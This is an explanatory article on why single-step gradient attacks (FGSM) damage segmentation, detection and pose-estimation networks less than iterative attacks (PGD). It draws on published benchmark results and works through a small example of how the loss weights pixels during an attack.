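# Why single-step gradient attacks are often weak against structured-output vision models while iterative attacks succeed

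## What are single-step and iterative attacks, and what is a structured output?

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a method for altering an image slightly so that the model's output is wrong. The alteration, or perturbation, is usually too faint for a person to notice. Most attacks find it using the gradient of a loss, which is also used to train the network. A loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer, so training adjusts the network to lower it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value changed slightly. An attacker uses this gradient to adjust the image so that the loss rises, and leaves the network unchanged.

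Researchers did most of this work on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Many vision models instead predict a structured output, such as a label for every pixel, a set of boxes around objects, or the positions of a person's joints. These models often still get much of their output right under a single-step attack, which uses the gradient once, but get nearly all of it wrong under an iterative attack, which recomputes the gradient many times, even when both attacks have the same limit on how much they can change any pixel.

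### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most an attack may change any number in the image. A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, each from 0 to 255, and ε usually refers to this scale, so ε = 8 allows every number to move up to 8 levels in either direction. The allowed images form a box around the clean one, called the ε-box, or L∞ ball in the literature. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested budgets from 0.25 to 32 and stopped there because the perturbation is conspicuous at 32. Some papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and multiplying their ε by 255 converts it to the 0 to 255 scale.

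The standard single-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived from one simplifying assumption. Call the clean image x, the perturbation δ, the loss L and its gradient at the clean image g. Suppose that the loss is linear everywhere inside the ε-box. Then

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

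with one term for each of the n pixel values. The terms don't interact, so the attacker can maximise them one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best allowed choice is δᵢ = +ε; where it is negative, δᵢ = −ε. Either way that term adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss. Putting the terms back together:

δ = ε · sign(g)

predicted gain in loss = ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁, is the L1 norm of the gradient. The direction in which each pixel value moves depends only on the sign of its gᵢ, so a value that barely affects the loss moves by the same ε as the one that affects it most.

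The predicted gain can be very large because n is very large. A colour image of 1024 × 512 pixels has about 1.57 million values. Suppose that changing a value by one level changes the loss by a millionth on average. With ε = 8, the predicted rise in the loss is still about 12.6. For a classifier with the usual loss, that would reduce the probability of the true class from nearly 1 to roughly three in a million. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that imperceptible changes work because many tiny contributions in the same direction add up.

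For some models the derivation is exact. Logistic regression scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels, so no perturbation in the box does more damage than FGSM's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% (at ε = 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is about 64 levels and easy to see). For a deep network, linearity is an unreliable approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along a random one. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports FGSM error rates of about 63% to 69% on the ImageNet photographs for budgets from 2 to 32, although the predicted gain grows sixteenfold over that range. Error rate isn't loss, so this isn't a strict test of the formula, but if the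 approximation were good, a budget sixteen times as large should have raised the error rate by more than a few points.

### Many steps: iterative FGSM and PGD

The obvious remedy is to stop trusting a gradient so far from where the attacker measured it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, broke the long step into short ones:

x₀ = x

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

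Here α is the step size and ∇L(xₜ) is the gradient at the current image, which the attacker recomputes at each step. If a pixel value is more than ε from its clean value or outside 0 to 255, the clip operation moves it to the nearest permitted value. A pixel value that went up at step 3 can come down at step 4 if the new gradient has the opposite sign there. FGSM cannot reverse a change in this way because it takes only one step.

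Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At ε = 8 this gives ten steps, two more than a pixel value needs to move from the centre of the box to its edge. They chose the number by rule of thumb, partly to limit computation. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten steps take about ten times as much computation as FGSM.

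This attack is now usually called projected gradient descent (PGD), where "projection" refers to the clipping. It is also known as the basic iterative method, I-FGSM and IGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats both single-step and iterative attacks as attempts to solve the maximisation problem of finding the point in the ε-box with the highest loss. FGSM attempts this in one step and PGD searches more thoroughly, but neither is guaranteed to find the true maximum.

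PGD also commonly starts from a random point in the box, whereas the older iterative method starts from the clean image. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library of attacks, implements the basic iterative method as PGD with an L∞ limit and no random start. Random starts let the attacker run the attack several times from different places and keep the most damaging result, which guards against an unlucky first gradient. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a handful of images from two small-image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers, so a single run gave a fair idea of what PGD could do on those classifiers. The experiments did not test whether the same holds for a network that labels half a million pixels.

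The label "PGD10" specifies the number of steps but not their size, so two papers can both report ten-step attacks at the same budget and have run rather different attacks. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* that their untargeted iterative attacks worked best with a step size α between a third and a half of the budget ε. At ε = 8, that is roughly 3 or 4 levels per step, compared with Kurakin's 1.

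### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning they raise the loss on the correct output regardless of what the model predicts instead. A targeted attack lowers the loss on a chosen wrong output, so its update subtracts the sign of the gradient instead of adding it. A single-step attack becomes x − ε · sign(∇L(x, target)), and an iterative attack makes the same change in each step. With classifiers, a common target is the class to which the model gives the lowest probability.

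Choosing a target is harder when the output has many parts. In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) randomly shuffled the list of classes for each image, so that, for example, everything that was "dog" should become "train". Pose estimation has no least likely class to aim for, so Shah and colleagues used the pose of another person in the dataset, picking one with no joint close enough to the original to count as correct.

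Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and computes gradients through it. In a transfer attack, one common form of black-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and applies it to the target, hoping that both networks share the weakness. Iterative attacks don't always work better for transfer. Kurakin and colleagues found that their multi-step perturbations were somewhat less transferable than their single-step ones. White-box attacks depend on the model's gradients being informative, and some models' gradients aren't, a problem researchers call gradient masking.

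### Three structured outputs and their scores

A semantic segmentation network assigns each pixel of an image a class such as road, pedestrian or sky. Cityscapes, a standard dataset of scenes photographed from cars, has 19 classes. For a photograph of 1024 × 512 pixels, the network outputs 524,288 labels, one per pixel. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2014) trained its networks with a loss at every pixel, and later work mostly does the same. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. The cross-entropy at a pixel is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class. FGSM and PGD both try to increase this average.

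The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). The IoU for a class is the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that belong to it in the true map, the prediction, or both. If 1,000 pixels are truly car, the network labels 900 as car, and 800 of those are right, the IoU for cars is 800 / (1,000 + 900 − 800), or about 73%. The mIoU is the average over classes, so bicycles count as much as road, however few pixels they cover.

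An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a position, a width, a height and a probability for every class, including "background". Some detectors add a separate objectness score for whether the box contains anything. The raw list is long and repetitive, so a final filtering step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the most confident box in each group of heavily overlapping boxes and discards the rest. For a photo of a dog beside its owner, this should leave two boxes, one for the dog and one for the owner.

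An object detector's training loss is the sum of a localization loss and a classification loss. In *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), the localization loss is a smooth L1 loss (quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones) between each predicted box and the true box it matches. The classification loss is a cross-entropy, over the object classes for matched boxes and over "background" for the rest. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, stress that a detector computes both parts from one shared network, so a perturbation aimed at either part also disturbs the other.

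Object detectors are scored by mean average precision (mAP). A detection counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a true object enough, which in Zhang and Wang's experiments means an IoU threshold of 0.5. Going through the detections from most to least confident, one plots the share of detections so far that are correct against the share of true objects found. Average precision summarizes this curve as one number per class, and mAP is the mean over classes. An attacker can lower mAP by making the detector miss objects, report objects that aren't there, assign wrong labels or misplace boxes.

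**Human pose estimation** locates a person's joints, such as the left wrist and right knee, in an image. One design, direct regression, outputs a pair of coordinates for each joint. The more common design outputs a heatmap for each joint, a small image that should be dark except for a bright spot at the joint, and takes the brightest point as the joint's location. Training typically minimises the squared error between predicted and true coordinates in the first design, and between predicted and true heatmaps in the second.

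PCKh, the score on the MPII benchmark, is the share of visible joints that a model places within half a head size of their true position. If the head measures 60 pixels, a predicted wrist counts as correct when it is within 30 pixels of the true one. An attack that moves every joint by 20 pixels would leave the score unchanged.

mIoU and mAP have thresholds in them too, which is why attackers don't climb them directly. A count that stays flat until something crosses a line has no useful gradient. They climb the training loss, or some variant of it, and hope that the score follows.

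Because models also differ in accuracy on clean images, researchers often divide a model's score on attacked images by its score on clean ones. Arnab and colleagues call this the IoU Ratio for segmentation, and Shah and colleagues report a relative PCKh. A lower value of either means more damage. Suppose one model falls from 80 mIoU to 40 and another from 60 to 36. The second has the higher ratio, 60% against 50%, but the lower score under attack.

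### One perturbation for every part of the output

Xie and colleagues treat each image as having a set of targets, each of which the network must classify. For an image classifier, the only target is the whole image. For segmentation, the targets are all the pixels, and for detection, they are all the candidate boxes. Xie and colleagues kept about 3,000 boxes per image before discarding the poor ones. The attacker wants the network to misclassify every target, but has only one image to perturb.

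An attack on a classifier succeeds once it flips a single label, no matter which wrong label results or by how small a margin. With a structured output, changing one pixel's label in a segmentation or losing one wrist in a pose estimate achieves almost nothing. The attacker has to break the prediction in many places with the same perturbation, but a change to a pixel value that hurts the label in one place may have no effect on neighbouring labels or even help them. In a street scene, this conflict is among half a million pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed a smaller version among the handful of class scores in a plain classifier, remarking that usually no single perturbation lines up with the weights of every class at once.

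Perturbations that meet this demand exist, at least for the undefended networks that Xie and colleagues attacked. Their iterative method, which ran for up to 200 steps on segmentation and 150 on detection, cut one segmentation network from 65.5 to 4.1 mIoU and one detector from 69.1 to 5.9 mAP. In their printed example, every colour value changed by less than 10 levels. When they randomly shuffled the same perturbations and added them back to the images, the scores stayed close to the originals (65.5 mIoU and 68.7 mAP), so the precise pattern caused the damage, not the amount of noise.

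## How large is the gap between one step and many?

On undefended segmentation networks, FGSM with a budget of 8 levels cuts the mIoU roughly in half, and ten steps of PGD with the same budget bring it close to zero. On pose networks a single step does even less damage, so the gap is wider. Most of the evidence comes from networks designed before 2019, and the gap depends a good deal on the budget, architecture and training.

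### Segmentation networks

Gu and colleagues attacked the networks PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes and on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes plus background. They also tested networks that had been through adversarial training, which attacks the network as it trains and mixes the perturbed images with clean ones. "PGD3-trained" means that this training attack took three steps. Every attack in the table below had a budget of ε = 8, and PGD started from a random perturbation and moved about 2.5 levels per step.

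| mIoU at ε = 8 (Gu and colleagues) | Clean | FGSM | PGD10 | PGD20 | PGD40 | PGD100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, PSPNet, undefended | 76.64 | 36.76 | 5.21 | 4.09 | 3.64 | 3.37 |
| VOC, DeepLabv3, undefended | 77.36 | 37.59 | 4.36 | 3.46 | 3.05 | 2.85 |
| VOC, PSPNet, PGD3-trained | 74.51 | 55.33 | 20.04 | 17.34 | 15.84 | 13.89 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, undefended | 73.98 | 43.76 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
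| Cityscapes, DeepLabv3, undefended | 73.82 | 42.79 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Cityscapes, PSPNet, PGD3-trained | 71.28 | 57.5 | 28.79 | 17.3 | 9.29 | 3.95 |

The undefended networks keep 48% to 59% of their clean score after one step and between 1% and 7% after ten. VOC has 21 classes including background, so a network that labeled every pixel "background" would get zero on 20 classes and at most 100 on the other, for an mIoU of at most 4.8. An undefended network under PGD is therefore about as useful as one that gives the same answer for every pixel. On Cityscapes it probably does worse than the best constant answer, since an attack can push pixels away from the correct class, while a constant answer still gets one class partly right.

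The trained PSPNet on Cityscapes has the most misleading FGSM score in the table. It keeps 81% of its clean mIoU under FGSM but less than 6% under PGD100, so testing with FGSM alone would make it look robust.

Arnab and colleagues provide a useful check, because they ran both attacks on nine networks at eight budgets. Their iterative attack moved 1 level per step and followed Kurakin's rule for the number of steps, so larger budgets also got longer runs. These are the results for PSPNet on VOC, where the clean score was 75.9:

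| Budget ε | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the iterative attack | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 36 |
| mIoU after FGSM | 48.9 | 39.8 | 33.8 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 21.2 |
| mIoU after the iterative attack | 51.1 | 30.8 | 16.5 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

At a budget of 1, the gap is negligible and FGSM is slightly ahead. It is also ahead on seven of the other eight networks. This is probably because of the settings. With a budget of 1 and a step of 1, the first step is identical to FGSM and already reaches the edge of the box. The second step can then only leave a pixel value unchanged or return it to its clean value, so the two-step attack perturbs the image less than the one-step attack. From a budget of 4 upwards, the iterative attack does more damage on all nine networks.

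FGSM also gains little from a larger budget. Raising the budget from 8 to 32 levels lowers PSPNet's score by only 8 points. Five small steps with a budget of 4 do more damage than one step with a budget of 32.

PSPNet is one of the networks with a wide gap, though. Segmentation networks usually take most of their layers, called the backbone, from an image classifier. Five of the nine networks used VGG, a plain chain of layers, and the other four used ResNet, which has shortcut connections that let signals skip layers. At ε = 8, FGSM left the VGG networks with 9.7 to 19.9 mIoU and the ResNet networks with 27.7 to 39.2. Ten steps brought the VGG networks down to between 5.6 and 11.9, and the ResNet networks to between 7.8 and 20.9. On VGG, a single step was already enough to cause most of the drop in mIoU. A good part of FGSM's apparent weakness against segmentation networks is therefore specific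 to those with ResNet backbones.

The two studies agree reasonably well about PSPNet on VOC: its mIoU is between 29 and 37 after one step and between 5 and 8 after ten. They disagree about FGSM on Cityscapes. With nearly identical clean scores and the same budget, Gu and colleagues report 43.76 mIoU for PSPNet, while Arnab and colleagues report 16.0. Arnab and colleagues shrank the images to half size and used a deeper ResNet (101 layers against 50), but neither study tests whether such differences could explain the 28-point gap. At still higher budgets on Cityscapes, FGSM lowers mIoU more than the iterative attack does. FGSM scores seem to depend on details of the set-up in a way that scores under a strong iterative attack mostly don't, which is another reason not to rely on any single FGSM score.

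### Pose networks

Shah and colleagues called single-step attacks on pose estimators "surprisingly ineffective". At ε = 8 on the MPII benchmark, the least affected of their networks kept about 75% of its clean PCKh after one step (FGSM) and about 20% after ten. After a hundred steps, every network they tested had lost over 95% of its score.

The damage varied by body part. Averaged over six networks, their untargeted iterative attack left 35% of the clean score for the neck and 24% for the head, but only 3% for the hips. They suggest that this comes from how the images are cropped: the head is in roughly the same place in most training images, so it is hard to make a network predict it elsewhere. If that is right, some of the PCKh that remains after ten steps comes from guessing where heads usually are, and the network may be getting little from the image itself.

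Targeted attacks need repeated steps even more. Shah and colleagues left the single-step targeted attack out of their results because they could not get it to work. With 20 steps, the two-stack hourglass network placed 66% of joints where the attacker wanted them, and with 100 steps the networks reached about 90% at ε = 8. Moving every joint to a particular wrong position with one gradient is much harder than pushing joints away from their correct positions in any direction.

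The gap is easiest to see in the study's results for images with several people, because these compare FGSM with a ten-step attack at the same eight budgets. The tests used the first thousand validation images of COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes, and scored the models by mean average precision. One model was "bottom-up", meaning it finds all the joints in the image and then sorts them into people. The other was "top-down", meaning a detector draws a box around each person and a pose network then works on each box separately. The attack on the top-down model targeted only the person detector.

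| Share of clean score kept (%), Shah and colleagues | ε = 0.25 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up, FGSM | 82.39 | 66.93 | 59.30 | 52.01 | 49.07 | 31.59 |
| Bottom-up, ten steps | 48.61 | 7.84 | 2.62 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| Top-down, FGSM | 92.34 | 82.13 | 77.87 | 69.50 | 64.40 | 51.06 |
| Top-down, ten steps | 87.94 | 52.48 | 29.50 | 6.95 | 2.98 | 1.56 |

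FGSM needs a much larger budget to match a ten-step attack. For the bottom-up model, ten steps with a budget of a quarter of a level do about as much damage as one step with 16 levels, which is 64 times the budget. For the top-down model, ten steps with 1 level roughly match one step with 32.

The gap matters in practice because larger perturbations are easier to see. Shah and colleagues showed 36 people pairs of clean and perturbed images, and estimated from their ratings that a randomly chosen viewer would notice the difference about 1% of the time at ε = 1, 48% at ε = 8 and 98% at ε = 32. An attacker using FGSM therefore has to change the image visibly to do damage that an iterative attack can do invisibly.

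One-step and ten-step attacks also cause different failures. On clean images, the bottom-up model found about two people per image, close to the true number. FGSM at ε = 8 raised the count to about four, while ten steps raised it to 119. The count rose so high because the ten-step attack filled the model's heatmaps with bright spots, and a bottom-up model has no limit on how many people it can report.

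### How many steps does it take?

The two papers seem to contradict each other on how many steps it takes to break a segmentation network. Shah and colleagues say that classification and segmentation networks break down completely within the few steps that Kurakin's rule allows (ten at ε = 8), while pose networks often need up to a hundred. Gu and colleagues say that segmentation also needs many steps, sometimes more than a hundred, and cite Xie and colleagues as evidence.

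Against undefended segmentation networks, ten PGD steps do nearly as much damage as a hundred. Gu and colleagues found that PGD100 lowers PSPNet's mIoU on VOC by 73.3 points, 71.4 of them in the first ten steps. On Cityscapes, the first ten steps account for 99% of the drop. The figure of more than a hundred steps is weak evidence against this, because 200 steps was the limit set for Xie's attack, not the number it needed. That attack also used a different update from PGD and a loss that counted only pixels the network still classified correctly.

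Long attacks matter mainly for adversarially trained networks, and how much they matter depends on the training. The PGD3-trained PSPNet on Cityscapes falls from 28.79 mIoU at ten steps to 17.3 at twenty, 9.29 at forty and 3.95 at a hundred, with no sign that it has stopped falling. Gu and colleagues trained the same architecture against a seven-step attack, and it scored 26.00, 24.75, 23.86 and 22.8 at the same step counts, which is nearly flat from ten steps onward. Training against very short attacks can therefore be the reason a network has to be tested with long ones.

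Testing with too few attack steps can also rank defences in the wrong order. At ten steps, the PGD3-trained network scored slightly higher than the PGD7-trained one (28.79 against 26.00). At a hundred steps, its score fell almost to zero, while the PGD7-trained network lost only another 3 points. The ranking also changed on VOC for DDCAT, a defence by Xu, Zhao and Jia. Its PSPNet scored 28.46 at ten steps, well ahead of the two networks trained with ordinary PGD, but 10.51 at a hundred, behind both.

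Pose networks are probably slower to break than segmentation networks, but the difference is smaller than the "stark contrast" that Shah and colleagues describe. They took their segmentation figures from Arnab and colleagues, whose ten-step attack at ε = 8 left the nine VOC networks with 10% to 28% of their clean scores. Those networks were still some way from complete breakdown, and their results overlap with the pose results. After ten steps at the same budget, the direct-regression network DeepPose kept 6.8% of its PCKh, and DLCM, a network that models how body parts fit together, kept 21.6%.

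But Arnab's attack moved 1 level per step, whereas the pose attacks moved roughly 3 or 4. The PGD10 results of Gu and colleagues are a fairer comparison, because their steps of 2.5 levels are closer in size to those of the pose attacks. They left undefended segmentation networks with scores of 1% to 7%. So segmentation networks do fail in fewer steps when the step sizes are similar, though some of the difference arises because the pose score ignores errors of up to half a head. Pose networks can also fail quickly. In a separate test, ten steps against the depth-estimating part of a 3D pose network raised its average joint error from 60 to 360, about what an untrained network would get.

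### Current architectures

The segmentation results so far all come from convolutional networks designed in 2017 or earlier, so they are best treated as historical. Many newer segmentation networks use a transformer backbone, which relates distant parts of the image directly instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. This change, or eight years of better accuracy, might have made them harder to attack.

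Attacks with many steps still defeat newer segmentation models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), the largest recent test, evaluated 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. It attacked the segmentation models with 20 steps of PGD and of two PGD variants designed for segmentation. At ε = 8, almost all of them failed completely, including SegFormer, a transformer, and InternImage, a large modern convolutional network. The scores were so close to zero that they could not be used to compare models or to look for a relation between accuracy and robustness.

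The same models held up somewhat better against attacks that limited the perturbation's overall length (the L2 norm) instead of the change to each pixel value. Under that limit, more accurate models also tended to be more robust. The two limits aren't on a common scale, so these results don't show that one attack is inherently weaker. They do show that "fails completely" describes how the models perform under a particular type and size of perturbation.

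In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, the researchers ran iterative attacks on segmentation models but not FGSM, so the results don't show the size of the gap. A modern transformer might keep half its score after one step, as PSPNet does, or nearly all of it, or very little. Iterative attacks at ε = 8 reduce every model's score to near zero, so comparing the two attacks at budgets of 1 or 2 would be more informative.

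Detectors, by contrast, kept enough of their accuracy under the basic iterative method and PGD for some models to stand out, among them DINO and RTMDet with large backbones. A detector's accuracy on clean images did not predict how well it would do under attack. These results don't show that detectors are sturdier than segmentation networks, because the segmentation models faced attacks made for segmentation, while the researchers deliberately used general-purpose attacks that run on any detector. They acknowledge that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection.

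The researchers chose 20 steps because earlier work had found that number sufficient, especially for ranking models. The table from Gu and colleagues supports this choice for undefended networks, where going from 20 steps to 100 changes the mIoU by less than one point. The choice is riskier for adversarially trained networks, because even the ranking can change after step 20. On VOC, DDCAT's PSPNet is ahead of the PGD3-trained one at 20 steps (19.03 against 17.34) but behind it at 100 (10.51 against 13.89).

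### Is the gap larger than for classifiers?

The evidence from measurements for a large gap between single-step and iterative attacks on structured-output models is less clear than one might expect. People who work on these models often assume the gap is large, and they have good reasons to, since one perturbation has to spoil many predictions at once.

FGSM is far from perfect against classifiers too. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet classifier still labelled about a third of photographs correctly under FGSM, and Shah and colleagues take it as established that about ten steps can completely break such classifiers. This fall from a third to nearly nothing looks similar to PSPNet's fall from 36.76 to 5.21 mIoU on VOC. Going by the raw numbers, the gap between one step and many is about the same for segmentation and classification.

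The raw numbers aren't comparable, however, because IoU is a harsher score than accuracy. If the network labels a car pixel as road, the error lowers the IoU of cars, which have lost a pixel, and of road, which has gained a false one. Suppose that all classes are the same size, that a share a of each class's pixels is correct, and that the errors are spread evenly, so that every class gains as many false pixels as it loses true ones. Then each class has

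IoU = a / (2 − a)

Under this assumption, an mIoU of 36.76 corresponds to about 54% of pixels being correct, and 5.21 to about 10%. Real classes are very unequal in size, so these percentages are illustrative, not estimates. They still suggest that FGSM leaves a larger share of labels intact in segmentation than in ImageNet classification, and that the gap between single-step and iterative attacks is wider when measured in correct labels than in mIoU.

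Some of FGSM's greater success on ImageNet may also come from the choice of classes, regardless of how many outputs the network has. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog, while VOC has one class for all dogs. A small perturbation is therefore often enough to change an ImageNet label, and confusing two kinds of terrier counts as a complete failure.

IoU under attack is also more ambiguous than accuracy. A classifier with 35% accuracy under attack still labels about a third of the images correctly and gets the rest wrong. Arnab and colleagues compute IoU over all the pixels of the dataset together, so a score of 35 could come from images that are each partly broken, or from a mixture of ruined and untouched images. If every image is partly broken, the likely cause is competition between pixels for one perturbation, whereas a mixture would suggest a cause specific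 to particular images, such as an uninformative gradient.

Pose estimation is more likely to have a truly larger gap, since the least affected network keeps three quarters of its score after a single step. Shah and colleagues report that FGSM lowers PCKh by about 30% in pose estimation and IoU by about 80% in segmentation. They don't state the perturbation budget, and 80% is high compared with the results of Arnab and colleagues, whose nine VOC networks lost between 47% and 79% of their IoU at ε = 8. Pose networks still lose a smaller share of their score than all nine, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because PCKh is more lenient. A shift too small to change PCKh can still lower IoU at the edge of a segmented object.

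An experiment to settle the question would fit the same backbone with a classification output and, separately, a segmentation output, train both networks on the same classes, attack them with the same budget and step sizes, and measure the share of labels each attack flips. None of these studies does this. Their comparisons vary the architecture, training data, number of classes and metric all at once, and any of these could produce a gap of the size they report.

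## What goes wrong when one gradient must change thousands of pixel labels?

Whatever the exact size of the gap, an attack on a segmentation network differs from an attack on a classifier in one way that is easy to write down: its gradient is a sum over pixels. "Pixel" here means a position in the output map, which gets a label, and "input value" means one of the numbers in the image that the attacker can change. Over N pixels, the averaged cross-entropy is

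L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N, with Lᵢ = −log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the true class at pixel i. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Each gᵢ covers the whole image because the label at one position depends on surrounding input values, often over a large area. FGSM adds up half a million of these gradients and keeps only the sign of the total for each input value. Even if the step raises the average loss, it may not produce the many wrong labels the attacker wants.

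### Wrong pixels carry the most weight

At each pixel, the network gives every class k a score uₖ, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities pₖ that add up to 1. Differentiating −log p for the true class y gives

∂L/∂uₖ = pₖ − 1 for the true class, and pₖ for every other class

By the chain rule, a pixel's gradient is the sum over classes of these factors, each multiplied by the gradient of uₖ with respect to the image. The factors depend only on how confident the network is. If the true class has probability 0.99, its factor is −0.01 and the other classes' factors add up to 0.01. If the true class has probability 0.01, its factor is −0.99 and the others add up to 0.99. The badly wrong pixel therefore has 99 times the weight of the confidently correct one in the sum over pixels, though each pixel's contribution also depends on how sensitive its scores are to the image.

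Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, blame this weighting for the poor performance of cross-entropy as an attack loss. With K classes and p the probability of the true class, they bound the length of the vector of factors:

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p)² ≤ ‖∇ᵤL‖² ≤ (1 − p)² + (1 − p)

Both bounds grow as p falls to zero, so the most confidently wrong pixels have the most influence on the attack. This suits training, which should concentrate on the network's mistakes to lower the loss. An attacker who increases the same loss also concentrates on these pixels, but gains nothing from them because they are already misclassified.

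The weighting does little harm to FGSM against a classifier. There is only one label, so a factor of 0.01 shrinks every component of the gradient equally, and taking the sign removes the effect unless the gradient has been rounded to zero. The weighting becomes a problem when the attacker adds up gradients with very different factors.

A rough calculation suggests that pixels the network mislabels before the attack can dominate the sum. Two of the networks that Croce and colleagues tested on VOC labelled about 93% of pixels correctly on clean images. Suppose the true class has probability 0.99 at every correct pixel and 0.1 at every wrong one. The correct pixels then have a total weight of 0.93 × 0.01 = 0.0093, and the wrong ones 0.07 × 0.9 = 0.063. The wrong pixels, 7% of the total, would supply about 87% of the weight. Real networks have many borderline pixels, which would make the imbalance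 smaller.

Gu and colleagues measured something close to this when they attacked an adversarially trained PSPNet on VOC with PGD. Misclassified pixels accounted for most of the loss throughout the attack. But their share of the loss exaggerates their share of the gradient, because the loss at a wrong pixel has no upper limit, while its weight in the gradient levels off near 1. A pixel that becomes still more wrong can double its loss with hardly any change in its weight.

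Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) point out in *CosPGD* that the loss can also keep rising without any more labels changing, because it has no upper limit. In one of their examples, 40 steps of PGD changed most of an image's labels to a single class. One region of the image did belong to that class, and its labels stayed correct.

### A worked example with three pixels

An example with three pixels and one input value shows how FGSM can step in the wrong direction. Suppose there are two classes, and a pixel's margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The cross-entropy is then the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). A pixel's weight is the rate at which its loss rises as its margin falls, which is 1/(1 + eᵐ). The model already misclassifies pixel A but classifies pixels B and C correctly. Raising the input value by one unit lowers A's margin by 1 and raises the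 other two margins by 1 each.

| Pixel | Margin | Weight | Change in margin per unit | Contribution to gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | −4 | 0.982 | −1 | +0.982 |
| B (correct) | 3 | 0.047 | +1 | −0.047 |
| C (correct) | 3 | 0.047 | +1 | −0.047 |

The contributions sum to about +0.89, so FGSM raises the input value. This makes A more wrong and B and C safer. Without A, the sum would be about −0.09, and FGSM would lower the value and weaken both correct pixels. At these margins, it takes 21 correct pixels to outweigh one wrong pixel whose contribution has the opposite sign, but on VOC there are only 13 or 14 correct pixels for each wrong one.

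Suppose the budget lets the input value move by 3.5 units either way. FGSM moves it up, which gives margins of −7.5, 6.5 and 6.5, so still only one pixel is wrong. Moving it down by 3.5 would have given margins of −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, with all three pixels wrong. Yet the total loss is 7.50 after the upward move and 2.92 after the downward one, which is lower than the clean image's 4.12. An attacker who picked the move with the higher loss would therefore get fewer pixels wrong.

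More steps would not help in this example. As the input value rises, A's weight approaches 1 and the weights of B and C approach 0, so PGD would keep moving in the same direction. The problem is in the loss, so it affects both single-step and iterative attacks. But a real image has over a million input values, and many of them affect the correct pixels without having the opposite effect on the wrong ones, so PGD has other ways to change the correct pixels.

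One remedy is to change the weights. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cross-entropy with a family of losses that multiplies each pixel's gradient by p^(1−q), where p is again the probability of the true class and q is a number the attacker chooses. Setting q = 1 gives the ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0, the weight in the two-class example becomes p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A's weight drops to 0.018 and the weights of B and C are 0.045 each, so the gradient becomes about −0.07 and the step goes in the right direction without leaving out any pixels.

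Matyasko and colleagues compared fixed values of q in 300-step attacks on three datasets and found that the best value depended on the data, the architecture and the budget. Their attack therefore starts with q below zero, which favours the more confident correct pixels, and raises it towards 1 as the attack proceeds. A single-step attacker would have to pick one weighting in advance.

### Cancellation between pixels

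The wrong pixel in the example does damage only because its gradient has the opposite sign to the others. If raising the input value had hurt all three pixels, A's large weight would have been harmless. Similar conflicts can arise between correct pixels, even when their weights are equal. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) observed that the loss gradients of two pixels may point in opposite directions. They were writing about targeted attacks, which aim for a particular false map, but the observation doesn't depend on having a target. They also noted that the image areas that different pixels depend on largely overlap, so an attacker cannot choose a separate perturbation for each pixel.

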